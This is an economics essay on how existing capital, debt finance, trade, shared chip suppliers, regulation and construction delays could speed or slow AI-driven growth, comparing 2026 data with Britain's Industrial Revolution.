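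Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model assumes research improves machines on all tasks through a single stock of ideas. In practice, companies have a strong reason to direct research at a task that holds back the whole economy, because that task is expensive. The model also has no separate category for digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI. Including either targeted research or digital workers would probably speed up growth in the model, but Coey does not provide an alternative model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

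The economist Pascual Restrepo argues in a paper described by Fortune (2026) that much of today's work may never be automated because it is not essential for future growth. Professional football might always need human players, for example, but a shortage of footballers would not stop a country from building more factories or power stations. If most of the work that machines cannot do is like this, the weak-link model overstates how much that work would hold back the rest of the economy. The argument applies less well to electricians and nurses, because other industries depend on buildings and healthy workers.

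### American growth in 2026

Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after an upward revision it linked partly to business investment in AI and partly to consumer spending. This rate does not by itself show a break with the past, because output rose only about 1.1 percent during the quarter, and 4.3 percent is what a full year at that pace would give. The 4.3 percent also includes population growth, while the historical 2 percent is growth per head.

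The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so its share of the 4.3 percent depends on which buildings, chips and software one counts. A construction boom can also raise growth before the technology makes anyone more productive. If AI investment is 2 percent of output and grows by half in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth, minus whatever the country spends on imported chips. If investment stays at that higher level the following year, it adds nothing further to growth.

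Output per hour is a better guide to whether AI is making the economy more productive. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had risen 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, or 2.4 percent by another of its estimates. Both figures are well above the average of 1.5 percent a year for 2007–2019 but close to the 2.3 percent that ITIF gives for 1947–2007. AI may have helped productivity growth recover, but growth is still within its earlier range.

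In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which starts in 2020, output per head is growing about 5 percent a year by 2026. The IMF forecasts that total output, rather than output per head, will grow 2.3 percent in the United States this year. The economy has so far stayed much closer to the slower simulation, but annual figures would not yet show a rapid acceleration that began only now.

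## How existing capital, trade and governments could speed or slow the change

How quickly AI could raise growth also depends on how fast firms can pay for new equipment, get it delivered and get permission to use it. Modern firms can draw on far more savings and suppliers than British mill owners could in 1760. But their old equipment still works, so they have less reason to replace it. They also share suppliers with every competitor, which can delay deliveries, and governments can stop them from using new equipment.

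### Investment in Britain and today

In *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021) estimate that Britain invested only 3.3 percent of its output at home in the 1760s. The table shows their figures beside two older estimates, in percent of GDP.

| Decade | Charles Feinstein | Nicholas Crafts | Broadberry and de Pleijt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | 8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
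| 1780s | 12 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 1800s | 11 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 1820s | 12 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| 1840s | 12 | | 10.5 |
| 1860s | | | 10.2 |

Crafts used Feinstein's investment figures but divided them by his own GDP estimates, which were higher for the early period. Broadberry and de Pleijt re-estimated both investment and the capital stock. They also valued everything at the prices of the time, while the older estimates use 1850s prices, so part of the difference comes from changes in the prices of buildings and machines.

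The economist Walt Rostow argued in 1960 that a country starts to grow steadily only after it raises investment from about 5 percent of output to 10 percent or more within about two decades. Britain took about 80 years to make that increase, according to the newest estimates, and most of it came after the 1820s, when the early cotton mills were already decades old. Overseas investment brought the total to almost 14 percent by the 1860s.

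Early industrialisation needed little capital. Between the 1690s and the 1830s, growth in equipment and non-residential buildings contributed 0.38 percentage points to annual output growth of 1.08 percent. Over the next three decades, it contributed 1.15 points to annual growth of 2.28 percent. These figures cannot show that investment caused the growth, because Broadberry and de Pleijt had to assume that manufacturers invested in proportion to the increase in their output.

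The United States put 21.6 percent of its GDP into fixed investment in 2024, according to World Bank data in Trading Economics' *United States* (2026). ITIF (2026) uses a narrower measure that excludes housing but includes research and software, and reports investment of 17 percent of GDP in the United States and 31 percent in China.

A higher investment rate lets an economy equip itself with a new technology sooner. Suppose the new equipment costs half a year's output and investors divert a fifth of all investment to it. An economy that invests 5 percent of its output spends 1 percent a year on the equipment and takes 50 years to buy it all. An economy that invests 20 percent takes 12.5 years.

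The richer economy can also start on a larger scale. If the sector growing 60 percent a year in the earlier two-sector example started at 4 percent of output instead of 1 percent, it would reach half of output in about seven years instead of ten. Starting four times larger therefore shortens the transition, but by less than a factor of four.

### Borrowing ahead of results

Most early British manufacturers could not raise money on this scale. Ventura and Voth write in *Debt into Growth* (2015) that outside finance contributed little to the Industrial Revolution and that the rich nobility neither lent to nor invested in the new industries. A mill owner who started with 1,000 pounds, earned 15 percent a year and reinvested all of it would have needed 33 years to build a business worth 100,000 pounds. With access to modern financial markets, an owner could raise the 100,000 pounds at the start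 if investors believed in the plan.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than 210 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings has reached 2.5 percent of GDP, up from an average of 1.3 percent between 2009 and 2024 (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). Britain's total investment in the 1820s was about twice that share of its output.

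Results have lagged behind spending on AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. If AI companies had to pay for data centres out of earlier profits, as mill owners paid for mills, they would be building far fewer of them.

Companies are funding a growing part of the AI boom with debt. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than 305 billion dollars of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' total debts and other commitments at more than 4 trillion dollars. Many of the commitments do not appear as debt on their balance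 sheets, because a separate company borrows the money and the cloud company promises to rent the building or guarantees the loan.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the investor's chips. If one firm then falls short of expectations, its lenders, suppliers and customers can all be hurt at the same time.

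Borrowing can make growth faster for a while and then interrupt it. Suppose a company builds a data centre for 100 million dollars and borrows 80 million of that. If investors come to expect less from AI and the building's value falls by a quarter, the company owes 5 million more than the building is worth and will struggle to borrow for the next one. A company that had used only its own money would have built less but could keep building.

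A crash in AI investment would also leave less behind than a railway crash might have. Broadberry and de Pleijt assume that Victorian railway track lasted 100 years and rolling stock 30, so later users could benefit from lines that had ruined their first investors. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. Data centre buildings and power lines last much longer, but the chips are a large part of the cost.

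### The limit set by saving

In his paper on growth modes, Hanson pointed out that growth can be limited by people's willingness to save or by existing wealth. A single company can get around this by borrowing other people's savings, but for the world as a whole, each new chip factory requires someone to consume less or invest less in something else.

AI investment is still some way from this limit. Nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend 957 billion dollars in 2026, a little under 1 percent of world output, and the research firm TrendForce expects a rise of about 60 percent in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If that spending kept growing 60 percent a year while world output grew 5 percent in money terms, in about eight years it would take up as large a share of output as all the world's investment does now. Well before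 then, AI would have to be raising output substantially, or households and other industries would have to give up a great deal.

Markets would impose that limit through interest rates. The Bank of England thinks demand for capital from AI investment may already be helping to push up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world. Higher rates encourage saving, but they also make houses, factories and government debt more expensive to finance. AI's effect is hard to separate from that of higher energy prices and public debt, which were also pushing up borrowing costs in the same months.

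The rich starting point helps most in the early years, when a new sector is small compared with the available savings. Once the sector is large, its own output has to fund most of its further growth.

### Equipment that already exists

Some old equipment can serve a new purpose almost immediately. American car makers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and switched their factories to making tanks, trucks and aircraft parts. People can use AI on the phones and computers they already own, over networks that companies built for other reasons. Britain in 1760 had roads, rivers and waterwheels that factories could use, but it had to build its railways from nothing.

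Equipment that still works also gives firms a reason to wait. Suppose an old machine costs 60 dollars a year to run, and a new one costs 40 dollars a year to run plus 30 dollars a year to pay off its purchase. A firm that already owns the old machine keeps it, because 60 is less than 70. A firm starting from nothing would have to pay for either machine, so it would buy the new one. But if the new machine cost only 20 dollars a year to run, the owner of the old one would replace it.

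Old capital delays modest improvements much more than very large ones. Statisticians commonly assume that machinery lasts 20 to 40 years and buildings 80 to 100. If machines lasted 30 years and firms replaced them only when they wore out, half of the old ones would still be running after 15 years.

Rinehart (2024) notes in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* that electricity began replacing steam in the 1890s, overtook it around 1920 and fully replaced it only in the 1940s. Automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace manual switchboards. Rinehart expects AI to meet similar delays because businesses have to reorganise before they gain much from a new technology.

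Existing equipment and buildings are less of an obstacle to uses of AI that need no new machinery. A law firm can subscribe to an AI service without scrapping anything. But the owner of a warehouse designed for human workers might have to change its shelves, floors and loading bays before robots could do much there, and may prefer to wait until the building needs renovation anyway.

### How long technologies take to cross borders

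Trade lets a country buy a technology that it could not have invented or built. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate how long adoption takes. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster.

Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) lists average lags from later work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri:

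| Technology | Year of invention in the data | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning yarn | 1779 | 130 years |
| Ships, from the early years of steam navigation | 1788 | 110 years |
| Synthetic fibre | 1931 | 29 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

The trend is probably real, but these numbers exaggerate it somewhat. By 2018 the longest possible lag for a technology invented in 1983 was 35 years, whereas a country that took two centuries to adopt mechanical spinning would still count towards the average for spindles. The internet also needed less new equipment than a textile industry, since many of its first users connected through telephone lines.

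How much a country gains from a technology depends on how widely it is used, as well as on when it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, find that differences in how long countries took to adopt new technologies explain much of why incomes in rich and poor countries diverged in the nineteenth century. They attribute the divergence in the twentieth century to differences in how intensively countries used the technologies they had. If a technology raises output by 10 percent in a country where every firm uses it, a country where half the firms use it might gain only 5 percent, however early it arrived.

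Countries tend to catch up with one another in their use of a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, estimate that they converge at an average of 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another, so a country that was slow to adopt tractors and telephones may well be slow to adopt AI.

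AI use in the United States also looks much more widespread than intensive. According to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

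A quarter of businesses took up AI within four years of late 2022, when most people first encountered it. That is fast compared with electricity, which took about three decades to overtake steam. But the survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters as an AI user, while the electricity comparison is based on factories that replaced their source of power. The 16 percent who use AI daily are a better sign of how far it has changed people's work, though even some of them may use it only for small tasks.

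### Shared suppliers

Modern supply chains allow companies in many countries to install the same chips within months of each other, a reach that steam engine manufacturers did not have in 1800. When one specialised supplier serves the whole world, every customer can buy each improvement, and the supplier can spread its research costs over far more sales.

The drawback is that a shortage at one supplier holds everyone back. Klein finds that the extra spending on data centres goes mostly to six companies: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and TSMC. Suppose ten countries each have a factory that makes a tenth of the world's chips. A fire that closes one factory cuts world production by a tenth. If all ten countries buy from a single factory instead, the same fire stops all production. A few chip plants can be a weak link for the whole AI industry, just as a task nobody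 has automated can be for an economy.

Companies cannot buy computing capacity that nobody has built yet. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by 5 billion dollars because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. When many companies compete for too few chips, some of their extra spending goes into higher prices instead of more computing. High prices encourage suppliers to expand, and Klein reports that investment further up the supply chain is rising. But new plants take years to build, so the shortage can last long after the investment is made.

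### Growth of 10 percent a year and more

Several modern economies have grown much faster than rich economies do today. The East Asian examples in the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu include China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. At 10 percent growth a year, output doubles in a little over seven years, so roads, ports, power stations and housing have to expand at a similar pace.

Besides copying existing technology, these economies could move workers from farms to factories, where each produced much more, and sell to richer countries whose markets were already large. A frontier economy has few farm workers left to move and no richer market to sell to.

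The advantage is fading in China. The country still puts 31 percent of GDP into productive investment by ITIF's measure, but the IMF expects it to grow only 4.5 percent in 2026. The United States invests 17 percent and is expected to grow 2.3 percent. In both countries, productive investment as a percentage of GDP is about seven times the growth rate. At that ratio, 10 percent growth would require investing 70 percent of GDP. The ratio is crude because growth also depends on the workforce and invention, and better technology could produce more growth from the same investment. Investment alone is unlikely to bring East Asian growth rates to countries at the technological frontier.

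The United States grew even faster during the Second World War, when it was already the leading industrial economy. In the official national accounts, output grew 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, for a total of more than 60 percent over the three years. This is the best evidence that a frontier economy can expand at close to explosive rates for a short time.

Much of the increase came from workers and factories that the Depression had left idle, which an economy can bring back into use only once. Unemployment fell from nearly 15 percent in 1940 to about 2 percent in 1943, which by itself would have raised output by around 15 percent. Millions of people who had not been looking for work also took jobs, and many employees worked longer hours.

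Wartime growth also depended on conditions that few people would accept in peacetime. The government rationed petrol, sugar and meat, stopped the production of cars for civilians and told firms what to make. It also bought what they made, so firms were sure of a buyer. This makes output hard to value, because a tank's price in the accounts reflects what the government agreed to pay. Growth slowed in 1944, and output fell sharply when the war ended.

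The war does show that an economy with spare workers and a single goal can quickly multiply its output of existing products. If AI and robots supplied the extra labor, an economy could have that spare labor without going through a depression first. But firms would still have to find buyers, build new plants and get permission to operate them.

### Governments that can pay for change or stop it

During industrialisation, the British state spent most of its money on war. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes Ventura and Voth, who describe rapidly rising taxes, constant wars and public debt of more than 200 percent of GDP. Earlier scholars thought this debt either harmed growth or made little difference, since money lent to the government could not go into factories.

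Ventura and Voth argue that government borrowing helped industry grow. Nobles who bought government bonds spent less on improving their farmland, where returns were low. Farms then needed fewer workers and materials, which left more of both for textiles and iron. Profits in those industries rose, and owners reinvested them. This argument holds only if the nobles were unwilling to invest in industry. Today the same investors buy both government bonds and the bonds of AI companies, so heavy public borrowing is more likely to compete with new industries for savings.

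Parliament also protected the new machines from workers who feared for their livelihoods, few of whom could vote. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops and smashed knitting frames and looms. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts.

Modern governments have much more money and many more ways to help. The US Defense Department paid for the research that led to the internet, and governments now fund universities, power grids and training on a scale no eighteenth-century state could afford. But they answer to voters who may lose out from a new technology, and they license or inspect many of the industries where AI might be used. Clancy mentions planning permission for buildings, clinical trials for drugs and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers.

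California used such powers on 11 November 2026, when it barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California imposed the ban even though Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles shows that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

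A good average record was not enough for regulators, who also have to consider rare failures that human drivers seldom make. The restriction was also narrow. A week later, Waymo's cars were still operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. One state could hold up an important use of the technology nationwide, at least for a time, without stopping its other uses.

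Members of Congress want similar powers over the most advanced AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast the models' capabilities grow.

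A law of the last kind would be new in economic history. British governments taxed industry and later regulated working hours, but they did not try to control how fast steam engines improved. Regulatory approval could also speed up adoption in some places. A hospital that hesitates to use an untested system might buy one that a regulator has examined, much as doctors prescribe new drugs because someone else has checked them.

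Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how long such restraints would last. Besiroglu accepts that regulation has slowed nuclear energy and human genetic engineering, but thinks the gains from AI would be so large that companies and governments would find ways around the rules. He adds that workers may lose political influence if AI takes over their jobs, leaving AI's owners with more say over the law. Clancy replies that these arguments assume AI is already very powerful. If early restrictions keep it from spreading, the huge gains and the political change that are supposed to remove them may not arrive.

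Waymo's case supports Clancy's argument as it applies to the early stages of a transition, when the technology is a small part of the economy and its benefits are easy to give up. Governments would find it much harder to sustain a ban on something that supplied a tenth of national income, so they may have the most influence over the speed of change in the first years.

### Obstacles that industrialisation removed

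Good institutions, education and cheap energy are also part of the modern starting point. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel lists seven features that distinguish farming economies from industrial ones and may have held back their growth. The table compares them with a rough description of rich countries today.

| Before industrialisation | Rich countries today |
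|---|---|
| Farming made up most of the economy | Farming produces 1 or 2 percent of output |
| Energy came mainly from plants and muscle | Fossil fuels, nuclear, wind and solar power |
| Goods and news moved at the speed of wind and animals | Aircraft, container ships and the internet |
| Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree | Almost all adults can read and change jobs |
| Many modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist | Banks, company law and elected governments |
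| Hatred of commerce and disbelief in progress were common | Most people expect technology to improve |
| Organised research played almost no part in growth | Research and development take nearly 3 percent of output |

Garfinkel compares early economies to the worst performers of the last hundred years. A country with bad political institutions can stagnate for decades and then grow very fast once it replaces them. Pre-modern states may also have had bad institutions, along with several other problems, such as a lack of fossil fuel and artificial fertiliser.

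Christiano objected that a long list of obstacles makes a sudden break less likely. If seven obstacles disappeared independently, growth would rise a little each time, which would look like gradual acceleration. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries and that some of the changes caused others. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it worth inventing labour-saving machines, and work in trade and manufacturing encouraged people to learn to read and count. Garfinkel admits that such stories are never fully satisfying.

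They also disagreed about energy. Christiano doubted that fossil fuel use fits the timing of faster growth, and Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little to world growth before the nineteenth century. England was an exception, since coal already supplied half its energy in 1700. The list therefore explains the late surge in world growth better than the early rise in England, which began while most of the obstacles remained.

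If Garfinkel is right, part of industrial growth was a one-time gain from removing these obstacles. Suppose they kept output at a tenth of what it could have been. Removing them over 200 years would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, and then the extra growth would end. Suppose also that a modern frontier economy produces 80 percent of what it could with better rules and institutions. Removing every remaining obstacle would raise output by 25 percent. Spread over 20 years, that would add 1.1 points a year, almost the same boost but for a tenth as long.

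A modern frontier economy therefore has much less to gain in this way, although the gains could come quickly. Poorer countries have more to gain, so if AI improved their schooling, medical advice or public administration, catch-up might raise world growth considerably while growth at the frontier hardly changed.

The comparison could understate how much is left to improve, because people tend to notice an obstacle only after someone removes it. Few farmers in 1700 would have considered their dependence on muscle power a solvable problem. Later generations may see dependence on human labour as a similar obstacle. Research is the other entry in the table with obvious room to grow, since its share of output could rise from 3 percent to 10 or 20 percent if machines did most of the work.

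### Delays that stay the same length

Some processes, such as concrete setting, do not speed up when the economy grows faster. Clancy points out that crops need a season to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and a robot may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice because the job itself produces the training data. Besiroglu replies that researchers with far more resources could run many experiments at once. For example, they could launch dozens of different rocket designs together instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. They could also replace some tests with simulations.

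Working in parallel helps most when the attempts do not depend on each other. It helps less with construction. A hundred crews can build a hundred power stations in five years, but they cannot build one in a few weeks. This delay matters more the faster an economy grows. Builders can use only the labour and materials available when they start, so by the time the new equipment is ready, the economy is larger and the equipment adds proportionally less to it.

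If r is the growth rate an economy would have with no delay, and new equipment takes T extra years to come into use, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g × (1 + g)^T = r

The table shows the resulting growth rates, assuming that the economy keeps investing the same share of its output.

| Extra delay | No-delay growth of 3% | No-delay growth of 10% | No-delay growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9% | 9.2% | 24% |
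| 2 years | 2.8% | 8.5% | 21% |
| 5 years | 2.6% | 7.1% | 15% |
| 10 years | 2.4% | 5.7% | 11% |

If equipment takes five years to build, the delay takes less than half a percentage point from growth of 3 percent but halves growth of 30 percent. Delays that are barely noticeable in today's economy could therefore decide whether growth becomes explosive. Investing a larger share of output would offset some of the loss, as would shifting towards equipment that is quick to make, such as chips instead of power stations. The calculation treats all equipment alike, so it overstates the loss if the slowest projects are only a small part of what the economy needs.

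Training people takes time too. During a four-year course for electricians or nurses, the economy would grow by 13 percent if annual growth were 3 percent, and would nearly triple if it were 30 percent. At the higher rate, schools would have to plan for jobs that might not exist yet, or that machines might take over before the course ended.

Faster growth would also make it harder for legislatures to write rules that still fit the economy when they take effect. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. By then the economy would be about 5 percent larger at today's growth rate, but almost 50 percent larger if it grew 30 percent a year.
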